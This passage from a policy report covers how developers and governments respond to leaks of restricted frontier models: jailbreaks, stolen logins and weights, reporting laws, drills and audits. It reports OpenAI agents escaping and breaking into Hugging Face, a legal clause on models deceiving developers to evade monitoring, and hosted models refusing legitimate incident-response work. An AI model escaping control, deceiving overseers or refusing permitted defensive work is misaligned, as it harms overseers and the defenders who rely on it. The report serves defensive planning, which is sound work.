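By that Sunday, security experts were objecting publicly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The letter had 126 signatures according to SC Media, and nearly 150 on 16 June according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They also thought it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders when Chinese open-weight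 models were only months behind.

Some critics of the letter were not defending the government. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. His criticism has some merit, because if many models can do the same work, defenders lose less when two of them disappear. But the signatories could still be right about the jailbreak, because it may have unlocked only the ordinary skills that Fable shares with weaker models.

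William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, did not sign. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, he said the reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real, but that such an abrupt cut-off would create chaos for partners in critical industries. This may be the most useful objection for a planner, since it would apply even if the government had been right about the danger.

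Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also started a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

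The episode mainly tested whether Anthropic could turn the models off, and it could. But it couldn't turn them off for only some users. For a restricted model with a few thousand verified users, a developer could record each user's nationality in its access register. For Fable, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, recording nationality would require identity checks on a scale that many users would resent.

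The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Some of them might be the people needed to repair the safeguards, so every role in a plan should have a deputy who could keep working under such an order. Defenders also could not count on moving to a rival's newest model, because the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

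### Hugging Face's investigation

In July, Hugging Face had access to the leading hosted models but could not use them to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

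Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. The team estimated that it did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team should test the model it plans to use on real malicious files. Harmless samples might not trigger the safeguards that would block the real work.

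Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider then offered a verified route for incident responders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has since opened one. It aims to decide on applications within two days, which is slow during an attack, so defenders should apply before an incident. They also need the self-hosted model as a backup, because the June order showed that a provider can lose the right to serve them in an evening. A small hospital without suitable hardware could have a security firm run one for it.

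### A contractor's login

Suppose an alert early one Saturday shows a data labeller's account using a restricted model that isn't listed in the account's register entry. Outsiders have had the login for nine days, but nobody at the developer knows this yet.

In the first hour, the person on call suspends the account, revokes its keys and ends any open sessions, because someone already logged in may otherwise be able to keep using the model. They do the same on each cloud partner's platform and stop any deletion of records. They phone the labelling company instead of emailing the account holder, because the outsiders may be reading that inbox. If other accounts at the same company have connected from the same addresses, they suspend all of the company's access, even if that means a weekend without data labelling.

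By the end of the first day, the team needs to know how the outsiders got in. If the labeller shared a password, closing the account has solved most of the problem. If the outsiders exploited a flaw that let them obtain keys, as the contractors apparently did in April, they can get another key until someone fixes it. The team also checks whether any law requires a report and by when.

During the first week, people read what the outsiders asked and what they received. They start with answers that stay useful after the access has gone:

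- If the model described an unknown flaw in someone's software, the developer warns the maker at once and treats the flaw as known to attackers.
- If it gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer takes the matter to the authorities the same day.
- If there are thousands of methodical answers on one subject, the developer investigates distillation.

If part of the log is missing, the team should assume that the missing part contained something harmful and grade the leak accordingly.

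In the first month, the developer checks whether other vendors' accounts have the same excessive permissions, and restores the labelling company's access once it meets the written conditions. At three months, someone looks for signs that the outsiders have returned or that attackers have used any of the exposed flaws. If there are none, the case can close.

Anthropic carried out much of this after the April leak. It reported no dangerous discoveries by the intruders, so no one has yet tested the hardest step in the first week, which is warning a software maker about a flaw that an intruder has just learned about.

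### A confirmed copy of the weights

Suppose a researcher sends the developer part of a file that a criminal is offering for sale, and staff find that the numbers in it match the restricted model's weights. This proves that the seller has some of the weights, though perhaps not all of them. To test whether the seller has the rest, police posing as buyers could ask for more pieces chosen at random. A seller with only 90% of the file would have about a 12% chance of supplying 20 such pieces, and under a 1% chance of supplying 44. The developer shouldn't wait for the results before acting.

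In the first hour after a suspected or confirmed theft of model weights, a named person takes charge while the team preserves records and investigates how the weights got out. The team also blocks all unapproved outgoing traffic from systems that hold weights, in case the thief is still taking other models. It moves its own communications to a separate system that an intruder in the company's email cannot read, and calls law enforcement and the national security agencies.

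Switching off the developer's hosted model after a leak would probably be a mistake, unless the attacker is getting in through the hosted service. The thief's copy would keep running, while the developer's customers would lose a tool for finding the same flaws the stolen copy could find. The developer does need to watch for jailbreaks of its public version that someone has developed using the stolen copy.

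On the first day, the chief executive and the government decide whom to warn. If they issue a warning, the thief will learn that the theft has been noticed and might hide or publish the model early, but if they stay silent, everyone else will be unprepared. One compromise is to tell the makers of the most important software first and set a date for the general warning, even if the police would prefer to wait longer. If the model is already public, there is no reason to delay the general warning.

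The first week is mainly for repairs, starting with flaws that the restricted model has already found but nobody has fixed. At the pace recorded up to November, open-source maintainers would patch fewer than 300 of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog in three months. Clearing the backlog in that time would take about 50 patches a day.

Nobody is likely to get every flaw fixed, so the developer has to prioritise, starting with flaws in widely used software that attackers can reach from the internet. It can lend engineers to the software's maintainers and give access to the model to defenders who are waiting for it. Where a patch will take too long, it could publish a way to switch off the vulnerable feature. This would point other attackers towards the flaw, but keeping the flaw secret offers less protection once a thief has the model that found it.

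Government could help with the volume. In May, a letter published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026) asked the national cyber director to bring government and industry together to plan for large numbers of AI-discovered flaws and for wider access among trusted defenders. The vulnerability clearinghouse set up by a June executive order would be an obvious channel for the warnings.

At the same time, the developer asks cloud companies and model-sharing sites to refuse the stolen model. It can send them a hash of the file, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. Recognising altered copies requires a comparison or fingerprint test like those described earlier, and the hosts must agree to run it. A company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them, and a company in an unfriendly country may ignore the request. Refusals would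 still make the model harder to get for people without their own hardware.

Over the first month, the police try to identify the thief and seize the copies they can find. But arresting the thief or paying the seller to delete the file can't prove that no other copy exists.

The developer may never have switched the service off, in which case there is nothing to restore three months into the response. By then, the developer should have withdrawn any risk rating that assumed the weights were secure and reassessed the model without its safeguards. It should also keep its next model's weights off any system the thief might still be able to enter. The emergency fades only as defenders finish the most urgent repairs, or when an equally capable model is freely available.

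No developer has publicly had to respond to a suspected or confirmed leak of a finished frontier model. The table lists the nearest real experience for the main steps in each case.

| Step | Nearest real case | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a contractor's access | Anthropic, April 2026 | Closing every route at once across several cloud partners |
| Reviewing what intruders did | Anthropic's reviews of its own logs | A review by outsiders, or one with large gaps in the records |
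| Switching off a hosted model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Removing only some of a public model's users |
| Comparing notes with another developer | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Recognising a shared incident within hours |
| Warning defenders and speeding up patches | Reporting of flaws found with Mythos Preview | Fixing thousands of flaws while a thief has the same model |
| Asking hosts to refuse a model | Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA, 2023 | Finding altered copies of a much more dangerous model |
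| Involving the police | Hugging Face and Fireworks AI reported their breaches | Recovering stolen frontier weights |

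## Reporting duties and the powers of governments

Under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer whose restricted model's weights are stolen usually doesn't have to tell the authorities unless the theft has led to a death or an injury. The European Union's rules go further on stolen weights but are unclear about misused logins. Since many leaks carry no legal duty to report, a contingency plan can't just tell staff to report whatever the law requires.

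### Who has to report

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must comply from 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its incident reporting also starts on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the Illinois law gives large developers another year before they must publish a safety framework.

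All three laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every covered company has to report incidents, but only large ones face a fine for failing to do so.

The duty also falls only on the developer. A cloud partner, contractor or approved customer that notices a leak may report it through the state's channel, as any member of the public may, but these laws do not require it to. Outsiders noticed several of the 2026 failures before the developer did, so the laws place no duty on some of the people most likely to know first. A developer can partly make up for this with contracts that require its vendors and partners to tell it about a suspected leak within hours.

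The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it has to show equivalent compliance another way.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds:

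- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

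The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same list.

SB 53 therefore counts weight theft as a critical safety incident only when it leads to death or injury. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly gives the same condition. The omission of property damage seems deliberate, because the bill's whistleblower protections use a separate definition that includes weight theft that damages property.

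The table compares the four regimes. The penalties are the maximum for failing to report.

| Regime | What it covers on theft or unauthorised access | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights | Not for such a breach under the Code; the Act's own definition lists only harms | Five days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
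| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Yes, the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Yes, the same | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

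For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million in California.

The deadlines also run from different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and would use up about an eighth of a four-month head start. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by investigating slowly. New York's law mentions both that moment and the moment when the developer determines that an incident occurred, but doesn't specify which applies if they differ. A careful developer would count from the earlier one.

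All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Under a literal reading, a theft of model weights does not qualify until it has hurt somebody, even if it is about to get someone killed. A court might read the rule more generously, but a plan should not depend on that.

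The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help much either. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Mythos's developer restricted it mainly because of its hacking ability. Yet if a gang used a stolen copy to do $2 billion of damage, directing it throughout, nobody would have to report this as a catastrophic risk that had materialised unless the authorities accepted that a stolen copy has "evaded" its developer's control.

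### Two leaks compared

The table shows what each regime would require in two cases, assuming the New York and Illinois duties are already in force. In the first case, outsiders use a restricted model for two weeks without doing harm, much as the Discord group reportedly did in April. In the second, a thief copies the weights and nobody sees any harm.

| Leak | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
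|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use for two weeks | Probably nothing, though the developer could be wrong about that | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weights stolen, no visible harm | A report within five days under the Code | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The state laws do not cover the intruders' harmless use of the model, because nobody was hurt and nobody touched the weights. If the intruders had used the model to injure someone, the clause on weights still would not apply, and the developer would have to report the injury only if it fitted one of the other three kinds of incident.

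In Europe, the duty to report a misused login depends on whether it is a "serious" cybersecurity breach. A developer could reasonably argue that two weeks of building simple websites was not serious. It would have a weaker case if the outsiders had reached a version of the model without its usual safeguards, as Anthropic's contractors did. Zhang and colleagues note that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers less reason to avoid reporting when in doubt.

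The stolen weights are a clearer case in Europe, because the Code lists their exfiltration as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. A provider that has not signed the Code could more easily argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet caused harm. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

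In the United States, a stolen model might eventually cause an injury and so become reportable, but the developer would first have to learn that its model was involved. If criminals used a private copy to attack a hospital and a patient died, investigators might never find out which model they had used. However, if a model deceived its developer to copy its own weights, the developer might have to report the deception even though nobody had been hurt.

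The states' list of incidents has a similar gap for escapes. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, no injury came to light, so the clause on loss of control would not have applied. Whether the models "deceived" OpenAI by exploiting a software flaw is debatable. The European Code would plausibly treat a model's cyberattack on another company as a serious breach. The states' list does not mention distillation.

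Ordinary data breach laws still cover personal data that an intruder obtains, and the AI duties in all three states apply in addition to any others.

### How New York narrowed its definition

New York's legislature first passed a much broader reporting duty. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered theft, unauthorised access, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also lists unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls as triggers, and both closely fit the failures of 2026.

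That version would very probably have required Anthropic to report stolen Mythos weights. It might also have covered the April access leak, and perhaps the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractor traffic. Those two cases are less certain because Anthropic judged the added risk to be low and could have argued that it had no evidence of increased risk.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought New York into line with California. The changes have some merit. Companies can tell whether someone has died more easily than whether the risk of critical harm has demonstrably increased, and developers that must file the same report in several states benefit from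 a shared definition. A vague duty could also overwhelm a small office with reports of minor incidents such as shared passwords.

But the shared definition is of little use for restricted models, because a report that arrives after someone is hurt can't help anyone prepare. Hochul signed the narrower text eleven days before outsiders started using Mythos Preview.

New York could still widen the duty without passing another law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of the same bill, authorises the new office to consider additional reporting requirements if they would make AI safer and more transparent. A requirement to report stolen weights would seem to qualify. California has no comparable provision for adding incidents. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer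 and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027, but this list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

Congress could override the state laws, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that the president could generally do so alone, despite a December 2025 executive order. Federal agencies can also affect the reporting duty without overriding it, because California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule or guidance document instead. A company that chooses this option violates state law if it doesn't follow the federal rule or guidance. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a contract to run a restricted model on government networks should specify who reports a leak there.

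### Making a promise enforceable

A developer can close much of the gap itself. Each state requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and fines them if they do not, though in Illinois this begins only in 2028. A promise to report leaks therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. The promise might read:

> If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that anyone has copied a restricted model's weights without permission, it will tell the named agency within 72 hours, whether or not harm has followed. It will also report unauthorised use of a restricted model within 72 hours if the version used lacked its normal safeguards, if part of the usage record is missing, or if the answers could still help an attacker. It will list all other unauthorised use in a quarterly summary.

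Under this wording, Anthropic would have had to report the April leak within three days, because the contractors had accessed a version without biological classifiers. It published its full account in August. An incident in which a contractor opened the wrong model for an afternoon, with the safeguards on and complete records, would appear only in the quarterly summary.

The same enforcement gives companies a reason to promise little, since a developer that writes nothing about leaks has no commitment on them to break. A developer that does make a commitment can withdraw it later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A regulator or large customer that wants a commitment on leaks will probably have to ask for it.

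*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious weakness if a model is stolen quietly, because only a few employees might know. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a data labeller employed by a contractor might have even less protection. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which could help.

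Staying silent about a theft carries another legal risk, because all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of a theft but kept publishing a low risk rating that assumed the weights were secure might break this rule, unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule sets no deadline for reporting a theft, but it makes it necessary for the legal team to review published risk ratings soon after one.

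### Powers over the model itself

The state laws give officials almost no control over a leaked or leaking model. State attorneys general can sue for penalties, but the reporting duties don't give officials the power to order a developer to restrict access. National governments and the EU have more options, but most of them apply to the developer and its customers, not to whoever holds a stolen copy.

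An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary vetting of frontier models before release in the United States. Officials can't learn of a later leak from this vetting, but it can help them respond faster. If they have already tested the model with its safeguards off, which is how a thief could run it, they won't have to spend the first days of an emergency working out what it can do.

Export controls are compulsory. The June order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so few other governments could cut off foreign users in this way.

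This power is useful against an access leak that the developer can't or won't close, such as a jailbreak spreading among foreign users. It is little use after a weight leak, because the thief doesn't need a licence and a cut-off would mainly hurt allied defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski make the related criticism that regulators pay too much attention to release terms and too little to how companies deploy and contain their models, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. Pre-release vetting doesn't cover deployment and containment either, unless officials also examine the test environments.

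Under the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine as large as the one for failing to report. These powers have applied since August 2026. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, which should lead to a better decision but would take longer. A recall works only while customers use the model through the provider's servers.

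The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories could give parts of it legal force by copying its promises into the frameworks that state law requires them to follow.

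### Plans for a government emergency

Reports and powers are of limited use if officials have to decide what to do with them during the crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written before any of the restricted models discussed here existed, examined how the US government would handle three emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. These correspond to an escape, a weight leak and an access leak, leaving out only distillation.

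Wasil and colleagues recommended a standing unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate government departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. A similar White House office already existed for pandemics. They also recommended that the government write plans for particular scenarios, agree which agency is responsible for what, and run regular drills to find weaknesses in them. They observed that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

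They also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their escape scenario, some of the company's employees are alarmed but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Amazon's chief executive could take the June jailbreak findings straight to senior officials, but a junior engineer at a cloud company who noticed a theft of weights would need another way to reach them. Officials also need to know whom to call, and New York and Illinois will require each large developer to file the names of three contacts.

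These recommendations draw on experience in areas such as counter-terrorism and nuclear safety, and nobody has shown that they would work for AI. The case for a standing unit still seems strong, because it would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. A government that waits for a leak before deciding who is in charge will also lose the days when a response would help most.

China already has more of these arrangements in place. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues point out that officials have used the same four-phase system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. But they find that China's current AI rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems, so the system has had little preparation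 for a stolen frontier model.

A plan needs triggers agreed in advance, and most existing ones concern what a model can do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed "yellow lines" that would prompt extra precautions and "red lines" that could stop a release. Under the European Code, developers are asked to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare. A leak plan also needs triggers for containment failures. For example, the unit might meet within two hours if a developer confirms that an outsider holds the weights of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. A suspected theft could trigger a private call to the developer and a check on which software makers to warn first.

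Other countries need warning too, because a thief could use a stolen Mythos to attack a hospital anywhere. Laws in California and Illinois allow officials to forward incident reports to the federal government and other parts of state government, but they don't mention foreign governments. New York's law refers to "other governmental entities", which might include them. Wasil and colleagues want countries to set up channels for urgent warnings in advance. One of the governments warned might be the thief, so an international warning should identify the systems that defenders need to protect without revealing how the developer detected the theft.

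### Could reports and emergency powers make things worse?

A report of a leak is itself worth stealing because it might describe an open route into the developer's systems or reveal that investigators are watching a particular suspect. California's legislature found in SB 53 that disclosing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, but hackers could still steal them from a state agency.

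Putting less in the report is better protection. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A first report of stolen weights could be equally brief, and investigators could read the sensitive details on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers require its auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy documents. The same arrangement would suit an emergency unit if some of its staff can reach the developer's offices within hours.

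Secrecy can also delay warnings to other companies. The public will see only anonymised, combined information, in yearly reports due to start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few frontier developers, even anonymous figures may identify a company, so officials might publish very little. Defenders at other companies could wait more than a year to learn about a weakness they share. An emergency unit should be able to pass on a technical warning at once without naming the company that reported it.

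Wasil and colleagues also recommend placing auditors inside AI companies, with privileged access to security information, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These auditors might notice a leak that a company would prefer to hide. But each auditor adds another account that a spy could take over, so the access register should list auditors too.

Another danger is that a government might use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes, help a favoured competitor or put pressure on another country. Whatever its motive, the June order showed how little prevented such misuse, since it was issued without details of the security concern or published conditions for ending the order.

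Several limits would make government orders harder to misuse while still allowing a quick response. The law could require the government to identify the trigger it is relying on and show its evidence to the developer, or to a judge with a security clearance if the evidence is secret. An order could expire after seven days unless the government renewed it with written reasons. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the June controls twice more during the 18 days they lasted. An order could also exempt the people repairing the model's safeguards and defenders whose access does not add to the danger.

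Officials could renew an order if they can still produce evidence of the danger. This would answer a government's objection that the order might lapse while the danger continued. Without that evidence, the restriction probably hinders defenders more than it helps to stop an attack.

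## Testing and auditing the plan

In April 2026 Anthropic contained the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it. A developer can stage a leak to measure how long its own containment would take. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for staged attacks on AI companies second for cost-effectiveness among all their priorities, and protocols for auditing the companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells staged attacks and audits. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the method and recommendations.

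### Exercises, drills and staged attacks

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a leak talk through a fictional one. A facilitator reveals events in stages, such as a Saturday alert, a vendor who doesn't answer the phone, and a reporter who already has screenshots. The exercise takes an afternoon and doesn't touch any live systems. The plan fails if two people each think the other decides whether to cut off a large customer, if nobody has a working number for a cloud partner, or if the group takes longer to decide than the plan allows. The facilitator should also send a key person out of the room partway through, and the plan fails if it stalls without them.

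A timed revocation drill tests whether the developer can cut off a user's access, which discussing the plan can't show. Staff misuse a dummy account that has a real user's permissions, without warning the person on call. Timing should start when the misuse begins rather than at the alert, so that it includes the time the developer takes to notice. It ends when the account can no longer reach the model by any route.

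If the account can reach model weights, the drill fails when the total time is longer than it takes to copy the smallest usable version. For a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each, copying takes 1.1 hours at 1 gigabit a second. Ninety minutes would therefore be a failure, although the April route led to the model's answers and not its weights. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* gives an alert time of 30 minutes, which a drill could check. In that time, a thief copying at 1 gigabit a second would have 225 gigabytes, nearly half of the 500-gigabyte file.

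One successful drill is weak evidence that the plan works. Even after ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, if failures are independent). Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. A developer that runs an automated drill every night, closing one dummy account, could run that many in two months. Drills that involve waking someone on a weekend will always be rarer, so the developer should report their results separately.

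Authorised break-in attempts test routes that the planners may have missed. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One person working for a few weeks is about the effort assigned to SL2 on RAND's scale, although this tester probably began with more inside information than an outsider would. The findings are therefore worrying, but a clean result would have been little evidence that the systems could withstand criminal groups or states. A developer that claims to stop a gang of ten professionals should pay for a test of that size, and should let some of the testers start with a data labeller's login.

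The developer fails the test if the testers reach the restricted model or its weights before a person receives an alert, or if staff can't reconstruct afterwards what the testers did. Getting in shouldn't count as a failure by itself, because skilled testers will usually find a way.

The developer can check a partner's logs by planting requests from accounts that look like ordinary customers and then asking the partner for its records. The partner fails if any planted request is missing, altered or listed under the wrong account. If its system loses one record in twenty, 59 planted requests have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Some of the requests should be ones the classifiers are supposed to block. With one such request on each contractor platform, Anthropic would probably have discovered that its biological classifiers were missing in the first week instead of the eleventh month.

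### Scoring what companies publish

Outsiders can read what a company has promised, though they can't run these drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and "we may" earns less than "we will". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

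Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best promise any of the twelve companies made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean security against a model being stolen or escaping, and they score it in two places. One criterion is whether the framework sets a level of security for each level of danger. On this criterion, G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, and Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not state how much security would be enough.

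The other score covers the security measures themselves, including any proof that they are sufficient and any outside verification. It ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon, which devoted nearly three pages to details such as encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40%. Meta scored only 10%; it had set a fairly clear target but written almost nothing about how to reach it. No company scored above 25% on outside verification.

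NVIDIA stood out for promising "regular safety drills" to test its emergency plans. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less for their escalation procedures.

The scores for G42 and Anthropic call for caution. SaferAI, the research group behind the study, discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

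The larger limitation is that a framework is only a set of promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they publish. The scores also reflect only whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can score as well as a good one. Anthropic's top-scoring framework dates from May 2025, the same month its contractor platforms began running without biological classifiers, a gap nobody could have found by reading the framework.

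### How much an audit can establish

Auditors need access to private records to find such gaps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The higher the level, the more access they want auditors to have to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and management decisions, and staff for interviews. The right-hand column of the table applies these levels to a leak plan.

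| Level | What Brundage and colleagues propose | What an auditor of a leak plan would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | The plan, the company's drill results, a test account and a selection of logs |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | The full access register, raw logs, interviews with staff and vendors, and the right to call a drill unannounced |
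| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | Records taken directly from the developer's and partners' machines, so that neither can select them |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | A way to confirm that no copy of the weights and no route to the model is missing from the records |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced reach AAL-2 soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in demand for audits, but they are open about what audits can't do. If they are right about AAL-4, no audit available today could rule out that a company was hiding a theft.

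They also propose that every audit finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would suit restricted models. For example, an audit of who could use Mythos Preview in May would have lapsed in June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations.

### The evaluators promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model,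 such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

The table shows what the two companies had arranged by late November.

| Evaluator | Works inside | What it examines | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How Anthropic trains, tests and deploys models | Anthropic pays for the work and runs a joint business group with Accenture |
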